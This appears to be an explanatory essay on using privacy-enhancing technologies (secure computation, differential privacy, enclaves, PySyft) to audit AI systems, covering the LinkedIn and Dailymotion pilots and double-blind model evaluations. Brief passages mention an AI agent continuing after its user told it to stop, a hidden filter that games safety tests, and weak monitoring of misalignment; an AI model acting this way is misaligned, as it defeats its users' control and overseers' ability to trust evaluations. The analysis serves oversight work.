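# Privacy-enhancing technologies as tools for verifying and auditing AI systems

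## What the 2023 paper proposed

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) are techniques that let people use data for an agreed purpose without disclosing it. Most of them come from cryptography and statistics, and they are usually used to protect personal records. For example, a hospital can let researchers compute the average weight of its newborns without giving them any patient's file. The same techniques could also let outsiders check an AI system while the company that owns it keeps its secrets.

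For such a check, the company can hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but whoever has them can run the model, alter it or pass it on. If the company instead keeps the weights, runs the tests itself and publishes the results, everyone else has to trust that it ran the right tests on the right model. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, argued that PETs offer a way to avoid both problems. The four authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and OpenMined, an organisation that develops open-source privacy software. Their short, exploratory paper considered which jobs in AI governance the existing tools might do, without running an experiment or building a system.

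### Structured transparency

The authors call their goal structured transparency, meaning that only agreed information is shared, only with agreed people and only for agreed uses. They took the term from an earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). That group asked who should be able to know what in any exchange of information, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with it. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces the answers.

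The aim of verifying a fact without exposing the private information behind it is old. A secret ballot gives the public a true count without revealing how each person voted. A bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard check that a bag is safe without seeing what is in it. Trask and colleagues also mention physicists who wanted to verify nuclear warheads without learning how they work, and who had begun to borrow from cryptography. This example is perhaps the closest to an AI audit, because in both cases the party being inspected has a legitimate secret and a possible motive to cheat.

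Both papers draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. On this view, people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* gives the example of a patient who shares medical data with a doctor for a diagnosis but would object if the same data reached an insurer or an employer. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that "access" is too imprecise a term. It is hard to decide whether evaluators should have access to a model until someone specifies which facts they need and what they will do with them.

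Nissenbaum's theory also addresses which information flows are right. Trask and colleagues leave that question aside because communities disagree about it, and cover only how to enforce a flow once people have agreed on one. They acknowledge that the tools can therefore protect a bad arrangement as well as a good one. For example, a company could train an algorithm on its users' online behaviour under perfect encryption and still use what it learns to manipulate them.

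### Four obstacles

Bluemke and colleagues trace the dilemma to four obstacles, which they call the copy, bundling, edit and recursive oversight problems. Their driving-licence example illustrates the bundling problem and can be extended to the other three.

A barman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink, but the customer's licence also shows a name, an address, a height and an eye colour. No barman would accept a date of birth cut out of the licence, because the photograph and the other details tie the date to the person. Because of this bundling, the customer has to disclose everything to prove one thing. The copy problem arises if the barman photographs the card, because the customer has no technical means of controlling where the picture goes. The edit problem affects the barman, who may be unable to tell whether the customer changed the date before showing it.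 If the city appoints an inspector to make sure that bars do not misuse the cards, the inspector sees the cards from every bar in town, and somebody has to watch the inspector.

Each obstacle has a counterpart in AI. An evaluator may want to know only whether a model gives dangerous advice, but handing over the weights also hands over everything else the model can do, and the company cannot take back a copy. A company may alter a model after the audit. An auditing body that held the weights of every leading model would be a tempting target for thieves and would itself have a lot of power. Trask and colleagues added the edit problem in a revision of the 2020 paper, and the addition was necessary for AI because companies change their models often.

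### Five components

To get past the obstacles, Bluemke and colleagues divide a well-designed information flow into five components, which they illustrate with a posted letter. Input privacy corresponds to the envelope, output privacy to the writer's choice to leave out sensitive details, input verification to the signature, output verification to the wax seal, and flow governance to a locked safe that only the recipient can open.

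Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. It protects both sides when an evaluator runs test questions on a company's model without the company seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers, so that only the holder of the key can read the answer. Secure multi-party computation splits each secret among several computers, which work out the answer together without any of them holding a whole secret. A secure enclave is a part of a chip that encrypts what it processes, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Remote analysis sends the evaluator's code to where the data is and returns only the result. Homomorphic encryption takes heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation takes less but needs many more messages between the machines.

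A sum is the easiest multi-party computation to follow. Suppose three AI labs want to know how many serious accidents they have had in total, but none will disclose its own figure. Lab A has had 7. It picks three random numbers that add up to 7, say 52, −31 and −14. Lab B splits its 3 into −20, 41 and −18, and Lab C splits its 12 into 9, −25 and 28. The first number of each set goes to A, the second to B and the third to C. Each lab adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the sum: 41 from A, −15 from B and −4 from C. These sums add up to 22, the true total, and no lab has seen another's figure. (Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that one of the three numbers alone reveals nothing about a lab's figure.) *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, from Google Research, describes a working service based on a related principle, from which Google can obtain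 only anonymised totals about a population.

With only two labs the scheme would fail, because each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Keeping the figures secret during the calculation doesn't prevent this, since the result itself reveals them. Output privacy means preventing this kind of inference. The main tool is differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise to results so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. An auditor could use it to study what a platform recommends to its users without being able to reconstruct any one user's feed. Bluemke and colleagues hope output privacy will also stop evaluators from reverse engineering a model from its answers. Differential privacy seems poorly suited to that, because its usual guarantee covers single data points, not the whole model. The authors also mention encryption techniques and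 rules that the owner sets on queries.

Input verification lets a recipient confirm where information came from, or confirm one fact about it. An evaluator needs it to be sure which version of a model is answering the questions. A digital signature ties data to whoever holds a particular secret key, and a public-key infrastructure records whose key it is. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. With tools like these, the customer in the bar could prove that they are over the legal age without revealing their date of birth, name or address. The authors also include watermarks in this category, which are patterns in a model's output that identify it as the source.

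Output verification means checking how information was processed before it reached the recipient. If an evaluator sends test code to a company and receives a score, output verification would show that the company ran exactly that code and altered nothing. Bluemke and colleagues see this as the answer to the oversight problem, because an auditor who learns only the results of targeted tests has little information to abuse. They name no particular tool for output verification, which is odd because an audit can hardly do without it. The obvious candidates are attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which software it is running, and zero-knowledge proofs that cover a whole computation.

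Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement. A company might agree that researchers can study a sensitive model only if a funding body and a group representing vulnerable people also approve. Secure multi-party computation also helps here, because parties who each hold a share of a secret cannot use it alone. A safety-deposit box that needs several keys works the same way.

### Five uses

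Bluemke and colleagues give the most space to outside scrutiny of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Open release would allow any kind of study, but the company would lose its commercial edge and its power to prevent misuse. It would also be deciding for everyone that a system with dangerous uses should be freely available. Bluemke and colleagues borrow a list of what can be released from the researcher Irene Solaiman: the model itself, material for judging its risks (such as the owner's own test results), and material for rebuilding it (such as the training code). A researcher who studies bias may only need to query the model. In the authors' view, access through a programming interface already deals with copying and bundling, and PETs would add evidence that the researcher tested the right model in the right way.

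An audit is of little use to the public if the company then deploys a different model. To address this, the authors propose a trusted registry of models, audits and findings. A person who receives a prediction would also receive cryptographic evidence that it came from a model in the registry.

In safety monitoring, the roles are reversed: the private information belongs to the users, and the model owner wants to check the model's behavior. The authors have in mind applications such as therapy apps, where a company needs to know whether its model follows quality guidelines but should not read the sessions. They suggest that the owner validate the outputs without learning anything about a particular user, but they do not specify a method.

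In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which does something like this for business customers who do not want the company to keep their prompts and the model's responses (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately. The new system examines related interactions together, because some risks only appear across many of them, such as when a user repeatedly probes the safeguards, several accounts coordinate, or an AI agent carries on after its user has told it to stop. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer holds. When automated software flags something in the content, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert, while the customer gets the full alert and may choose to share the content, for example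 in an appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review.

There was clear commercial pressure behind this. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that Anthropic was then requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) that Anthropic had its own alternative in public beta by late November. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), the data is stored in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys, and alerts go straight to the customer.

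Judged by the five components, OpenAI's August design is strong on input privacy and weak on output verification. OpenAI mentioned no attestation or proof in the announcement, only a plan to publish a technical white paper, so a customer who read it had to rely on the company's description. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues for building safety guardrails on encryption and remote attestation, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

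Google went further on verification, but for an easier purpose. *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, from Google Research, presents a system in which a language model inside an enclave reads people's conversations with AI tools and answers questions about them, such as what the topic is or whether the user is frustrated. The system releases only totals with noise added, and outsiders can inspect the processing. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the engineering. Slides by Google's engineers for a 2026 USENIX talk show common labels such as "business meeting" leaving the system as counts, while "alien encounter" stays inside. A therapy company could use such totals to measure how often its model breaks the guidelines, but not to identify an account that is planning an attack, which is why OpenAI's design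 needs a signal about a particular customer.

Some critics would reject both designs for personal messages. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* ("TEE" is another name for a secure enclave), which Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that secure messaging assumes a conversation is private to the people in it. On that assumption, an automated reader violates their privacy however well the chip protects the data.

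The paper's fourth proposed use is shared control of a model. Several organisations may pool data, computing power or talent to build one, and want a guarantee that none of them will exploit it alone. A company might give an outside body a share of control to prove that it obeys a rule. The authors also suggest that groups of data owners could bargain for information about accidents, and that employees could report accidents anonymously while proving where they work. Screenshots of Microsoft's Bing Chat misbehaving had recently flooded Twitter without such proof, and readers could not tell which ones had been doctored.

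Lastly, the authors take up Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, in which licensed private regulators compete to meet goals that governments set. Bluemke and colleagues imagine the market as a digital network. Interest groups submit tests, which run on the model owner's cloud. The results go back to the auditors, and the network records which models passed. The developer of an education app could then confirm that a particular version of a model is approved for use with children. The tests could run again after a small change to the model.

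### The case for open standards

These uses depend on one another, so the authors' most practical recommendation is to build them on open protocols. A researcher's test should feed into an official audit, and the audit should leave a record that an app developer can check later. The steps can't connect this way if each runs on a different company's closed software. The authors compare the situation to the internet, where devices from many makers work together because the standards are open and nobody owns them. They expected a rush of start-ups selling audit software, and warned that a single firm might come to own the infrastructure for AI governance, or that the whole system might have a single point of failure. They therefore wanted people to agree on the protocols before practice settled.

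### Four premises

Bluemke and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument. Put in that form, it has four premises:

1. Confidentiality is a main obstacle to outside scrutiny of AI.
2. Evaluators can obtain the facts they need without the secrets around them.
3. Evaluators can verify that the check itself ran as agreed.
4. The tools are practical enough for real systems.

If all four hold, a company can no longer refuse an audit on the ground that it would have to give everything away.

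The premise about confidentiality is plausible but covers only part of the problem. A company may also refuse access because it fears the findings, and encryption does not address that. Companies can protect secrets without PETs, too. In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting assessors from four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the protocols: assessors work in a secure on-site environment, under rules on scope, conflicts of interest and publication. This is an older approach, which relies on contracts and controlled physical access. The 2023 authors would answer that technical controls scale better, and it is hard to see how thousands of researchers could work this way.

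Sharing facts about a model without revealing secrets should work best for tests that can be written in advance. An evaluator who does not yet know what is wrong with a model often finds out by exploring it, which these arrangements restrict. Verification is essential because an evaluator who cannot confirm that the agreed code ran must take the company's word for it. Even a perfect proof would show only that the agreed test took place, and that test may have been a poor one.

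In 2023 there was little evidence on whether the tools were practical. The authors wrote that recent advances had made new levels of structured transparency possible, but that the field "still lacks the general-purpose software implementations necessary for widespread use", a sentence they had copied word for word from the 2020 paper. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) still described balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use as a challenge. For outside scrutiny, the 2023 paper cited one real project, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which planned to let civil society researchers audit recommendation algorithms at Twitter and Microsoft. The project had chosen its software, but the audits had not yet taken place.

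## Auditing recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. New Zealand's then prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, responded with the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by governments and internet companies to fight terrorist and violent extremist content. The signatories promised, among other things, to review whether recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees next, steer people towards such material. Outsiders had little means of checking this, because the evidence was in company logs that contained personal data and trade secrets.

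The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, the only real project the 2023 paper could cite, aimed to give researchers access to those logs. According to the launch announcement of September 2022, reproduced in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022), the partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft, and OpenMined was to build the software. The partners expected the first phase to take about nine months and cost about US$1.5 million. Rawhiti-Connell, in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*, pointed out that Meta, Google and TikTok had not joined.

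Accounts of Twitter's role differ. The original plan was for Twitter's machine learning ethics team to host the first test, in which trusted outsiders would replicate the company's own study of how its algorithm amplified content. Elon Musk took over the company a few weeks after the announcement. According to Luczak-Roesch (2022), in *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?*, the entire team that New Zealand had planned to work with disappeared, and the work was unlikely to go ahead. Yet Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention a collaboration with Twitter in the 2023 phase. OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, names two platforms where OpenMined installed the software, Dailymotion and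 LinkedIn (which Microsoft owns). The published findings also come from those two, which is fairly strong evidence that Twitter was a founding partner but was not audited. The phase ended in November 2023, nearly fourteen months after the announcement.

### How PySyft works

PySyft is OpenMined's open-source software for remote analysis. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains the procedure with a toy example, a log of text written by the old language model GPT-2.

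The owner sets up a server and loads the real log onto it, along with a mock version that has the same columns and format but invented values. The evaluator can download only the mock version, and uses it to write and debug a program, for example one that scores each of the model's answers for toxicity. The evaluator then submits the program with a description of the project. The owner's staff read the code, try it on the mock data, and accept it, reject it or ask for changes. If they accept it, the program runs on the real log on the owner's server, and the evaluator downloads the result.

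This is more flexible than an ordinary programming interface, which allows only the questions its designers thought of, and the evaluator does not have to travel to a secure building. However, the mock data has to resemble the real data closely, and at LinkedIn it did not. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mock data was smaller and cleaner, with values in a bell curve and few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data ran into trouble on the real data, and the researchers had to send further requests to learn what the real data looked like.

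### Differential privacy and small groups

An approved program can still reveal private information about individuals. If a researcher counts the lawyers in a small town who saw a certain advertisement, then repeats the count without one street, the difference may identify someone. LinkedIn therefore required the researchers to make their queries differentially private using the OpenDP software library.

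Suppose M is a method of answering a question that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so any answer is at most 10.5% more likely with a person's records in the data than without them. Someone who reads the answer learns almost nothing about that person, even if they already know everything about everyone else.

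For a count, the usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the answer, divided by ε. One person can change a count of people by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the scale is 1/0.1 = 10, and the noise is between −30 and 30 for 95% of draws.

If an algorithm recommended violent videos to 12,000 people, an evaluator counting them might get 12,013 or 11,978. An error of 30 would be 0.25 per cent, which hardly matters. But if the true number is 8, the evaluator might get 27 or −14, and the answer will be negative more than a fifth of the time.

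A better statistical method could not reliably detect harm to only eight people, because the limit follows from the definition of differential privacy. Removing eight people means applying the inequality eight times, which gives a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. Any answer the evaluator receives is therefore at most 2.2 times as likely if the algorithm harmed eight people as if it harmed nobody, which is weak evidence. For 100 people the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, so harm on that scale can show up clearly.

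An evaluator could reduce the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers, but each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. The values of ε add up, and the owner can cap the total, which is called the privacy budget. A total budget of 1 allows ten answers at ε = 0.1. Misleading mock data therefore hinders the audit, because each differentially private query that an evaluator uses to find out what the real data looks like leaves less of the budget for the audit itself.

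Privacy is also harder to protect when one person has many records. According to OpenDP, each of the roughly 70 million rows in LinkedIn's data represented the top-ranked post in a user's feed in one session. If a frequent user accounted for 50 rows, hiding that user's whole history in a count of rows would require noise of scale 500 at the same ε. LinkedIn was already familiar with this problem. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam et al., 2020) had described a marketing analytics system that protects all of a user's records together and enforces a strict budget on what the analyst receives.

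Differential privacy therefore suits the study of broad patterns, such as whether an algorithm treats men and women differently across a country. It is poor at detecting serious harm to a few people, and radicalisation may well be such a harm. A researcher can count over a longer period or a wider area until the numbers are large enough, but then knows less about who was affected. The data owner can also allow a larger ε. LinkedIn's own data managers set the privacy budgets, so the company influenced how small a harm the audit could detect.

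### What the researchers found

Four outside researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, analysed about 70 million records from LinkedIn and 10 million from Dailymotion without seeing any of them. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Chen et al., 2024) reported the results, and a 2025 paper by Wagh and colleagues repeats the main figures. The 2025 paper lists Chen, Bandy, Buckley and Bhatia, who wrote the 2024 report, under OpenMined's name. Most of what is known about the pilot comes from OpenMined, which has an interest in its success.

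The clearest result is about how concentrated the recommendations were, which the researchers measured with the Gini coefficient. This coefficient is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if a single item gets them all.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 | 23% |
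| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 | 48% |

Algorithm A is Dailymotion's main recommender and handles 77% of the traffic. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* presents the contrast as evidence that LinkedIn spreads content more evenly. The numbers differ greatly, but the two services are hard to compare. LinkedIn's feed draws heavily on each user's contacts, so different people see different posts, whereas a video site can show the same popular clip to everyone.

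Algorithm A's Gini coefficient of 0.68 is also low, given that the top tenth of videos gets 75% of the recommendations. That share implies a coefficient of at least 0.65, and it would be exactly 0.65 only if recommendations were spread evenly within the top tenth and evenly among the rest. A value of 0.68 therefore implies very little variation within either group, which is surprising for online videos. Noise or the grouping of the data might explain it. An outsider can't rerun the calculation without asking Dailymotion for permission again.

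The researchers also looked at how Dailymotion's algorithms treat suggestive videos. Algorithm A recommended videos across the full range of suggestiveness, while algorithms B and C recommended none that scored above 0.5. Wagh and colleagues take the sharp cut-off as a sign that Dailymotion separates such content on purpose, perhaps to protect advertisers or comply with regulation. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Both descriptions may be right, but they depend on a score that Dailymotion itself calculated from signals of violence and sexual content, so the audit would have missed any kind of harmful video that the score misses.

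At LinkedIn, technology, finance and law accounted for a share of posts two to three times their share of US employment. Wagh and colleagues describe this as the discovery of subtle algorithmic bias, which goes too far. Lawyers are more likely than builders to use LinkedIn, so the imbalance could exist without any algorithm. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have needed to know which posts it did not recommend, or to run an experiment in which some users got a different ranking, as companies do. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025), from an international project that had pressed for a pilot of this kind, concluded that the best methods for studying a recommender's effects on its users are those companies use internally.

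None of the reported findings concerned terrorist or extremist content. This is forgivable in a first test of the software, but it left the question that prompted the project unanswered.

### Whether the barriers have fallen

In its case study, OpenMined concluded that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. The pilot supports a narrower claim about privacy. Four outsiders got useful statistics from tens of millions of sensitive records, so a company that refuses a similar request today on privacy grounds alone owes an explanation. The pilot does not show that the same is true of requests about small groups or individual cases.

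The case for intellectual property protection is weaker, because differential privacy is designed to hide information about individuals rather than businesses. A competitor might like to know that one algorithm handles 77% of Dailymotion's traffic, for example, and noise calibrated to one user would barely change that figure. Trade secrets were safe because their owner could reject any query. OpenMined's case study says that every query had a differential privacy guarantee, but Wagh and colleagues say that Dailymotion chose manual approval of each query, while LinkedIn chose differential privacy. They also describe the Gini calculation as differentially private, so the two methods may have overlapped. Dailymotion's main safeguard was therefore an employee reading each request, which works for four researchers but would be slow for hundreds.

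A veto is a large concession in an audit because it lets the owner refuse the most embarrassing questions. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner runs the code and sees the real answer before deciding whether to release it. Neither company seems to have abused this power, and Dailymotion allowed publication of an unflattering figure. But both companies had volunteered, so their conduct is weak evidence of how a company with something to hide would behave.

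The owners also chose and supplied the data, and nothing proved that the logs were complete. OpenMined has proposed five versions of its system, and Beers and Toner say the Dailymotion pilot used the simplest. OpenMined says that in this version the evaluator has to trust that the owner has not faked, swapped or tampered with the data. The more advanced versions would add checks, but Beers and Toner still listed protection against deleted logs as a future feature. If LinkedIn had secretly removed a million unfavorable rows, the researchers' code would still have run without errors and produced a wrong answer. The pilot is good evidence for the 2023 paper's premise that evaluators can obtain facts without the surrounding secrets, but almost no evidence for its premise that they can verify the check.

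### Legal compulsion

Beers and Toner accept the point about the veto. They reply that the technology removes the respectable reasons for refusing, and that legislation should deal with companies that refuse anyway. Their example is the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. They also want the law to protect evaluators from account suspensions and lawsuits.

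The European Union already has such a law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The regulator can then require the company to provide internal data. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

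The company cannot refuse the request outright, but it has 15 days to ask for a change if it does not have the data, or if providing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, which could be remote analysis, and the regulator decides. This is a sensible answer to the problem of intellectual property because it takes the company's secrets into account without letting the company make the final decision.

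Article 40 still leaves gaps. It covers only research on systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. The European Commission has designated LinkedIn as a very large platform but not Dailymotion, so a researcher could now compel only one of the two companies in the pilot to provide data. The article covers AI developers only if they run a large enough platform or search engine. A legal order also doesn't prove that the logs are complete, although the threat of a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover gives companies a reason to be honest. The Commission has shown that it will use its powers, fining X (formerly Twitter) €120 million in December 2025 for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Access to public data is easier to enforce than access to internal logs, since anyone can see what a public page contains.

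### Evaluators inside the company

PySyft requires evaluators to finish their program before they see any real records. Even a legal right to an answer is therefore of limited use to an evaluator who has to explore the data before knowing what to ask.

Anthropic has tried an arrangement that leaves more room for exploration. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports, which gives METR more freedom over what it publishes than the researchers at Dailymotion had over their questions.

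A METR review published five days later shows what an evaluator can learn from individual cases. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator restricted to approved queries could have counted the monitoring system's alerts, but it might never have thought to ask about the cases the system handled badly, and it would have learned little about them from a noisy total.

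The public cannot inspect those examples either, and has to trust METR's reading of them. METR depends on Anthropic continuing to let its people in, much as OpenMined depended on LinkedIn. Six people can also examine only a limited amount of material closely. Remote analysis would be more useful after such an investigation than in place of it. Once someone inside has found a problem and worked out how to measure it, many researchers could run the same test on other companies' logs.

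## Testing a secret model with secret questions in a secure enclave

In the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits, only the platforms had information to keep secret. People who test language models often need to keep their questions secret too, because a test loses much of its value once the model owner has seen it. If the questions get into the training data, the next model may do well just by memorizing them. Some questions are also sensitive, such as those a government writes to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

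Most outside evaluators today have what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot see its internals. The questions usually go through the company's interface, so the company receives them in plain text. The evaluator cannot verify any promise by the company not to keep them, and even an honest company may accidentally include them in its training data. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but companies rarely hand over the weights of a model that, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

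It is unclear how common leaked questions are. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and others as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of 31 models. The study's abstract mentions "substantial instances" in tests of mathematical reasoning but gives no fraction, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The effect on scores is better established. Schaeffer and others (2026) found that leaked questions inflate scores, and that the inflation grows with the amount of leakage and the size of the model.

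In principle, a secure enclave can keep both the model and the test questions secret. The model's owner and the tester send them to a machine that neither can look into, and only the agreed result comes out.

### How an enclave proves what it runs

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so outsiders can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip.

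When an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

The software inside the enclave could still send the data to someone, so the evaluator needs to know exactly what that software is. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the full set of hashes, and this signed report is the attestation.

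A hash is of little use to an evaluator who does not know which software it belongs to. The software's makers therefore publish the source code and a procedure that turns it into exactly the same file every time, which is called a reproducible build. Anyone can follow the procedure, compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the report. If the enclave is running a doctored version, the hashes will differ, and one honest person who publishes the mismatch can expose it.

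The evaluator sends nothing until three checks succeed. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, every hash must match, and the report must contain a random number the evaluator has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also includes a fresh public key for the enclave, which the evaluator uses to encrypt the questions so that only this enclave can read them.

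Even when everything works, users have to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in code, because these are closed-source. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are identical for all customers, which makes it hard to target one victim through them.

### Two parties with secret code

Enclaves were invented to protect customers from the company whose computers they rent. In an evaluation, two customers who distrust each other share the machine. This is manageable if both can read all the software. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes two balances, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Both read the program, check its hash and send in their balances.

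A model owner cannot be this open, because the code that runs its model contains trade secrets. The evaluator's grading code may contain some too. But if either side hides its code, the other cannot be sure the hidden code won't copy its data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues propose to solve this with redactions. Even secret model code consists of small operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that public software libraries provide. The owner can therefore show most of its code and black out the sensitive passages. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator then knows that the passages cannot send the questions anywhere, even without knowing what they calculate. PySyft, the software from the LinkedIn audit, handles the exchange, and the enclave runs nothing until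 both sides have approved the code. The only extra power of whoever rents the machine is to switch it off.

This idea is clever, but it protects secrecy better than accuracy. An owner who wanted a good score could build a filter that recognises dangerous questions and forces a refusal, using only harmless operations such as addition and multiplication. If the owner hid the filter in a redacted passage, the check would not catch it.

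An evaluator's hidden code could also leak parts of the model's weights through the agreed result, by encoding them in what looks like a list of scores. This would not require network access. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's list of operations should exclude any that leak intellectual property, but the owner would presumably also have to limit the size and format of the result.

### The 2024 trial

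OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) first tried the arrangement in 2024, using public material instead of real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI.

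Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to do. (Beers and Toner say only that the run took "under two hours".) These figures exclude the permissions that each organisation had to collect beforehand. The team listed that burden as something to assess but published no figure for it.

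The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve and run a test, which nobody had demonstrated with this hardware before. It did not test hidden code, since the evaluator could see GPT-2's whole design and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Five rows are far too few to draw conclusions about a model, though that was not the purpose.

### The Gemini pilots

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, in a secure enclave with questions that Google could not see. The testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI.

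AVERI's questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed the set, which covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU.

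According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the model's responses. AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff graded them. Human grading improves the test because a person can notice a strange or evasive answer that an automatic score would miss.

The technical report gives no scores, number of questions or running times. According to MINT Research's description of AVERI's account, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, and published no safety score. The pilots therefore provide evidence about the method but no public information about Gemini. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind.

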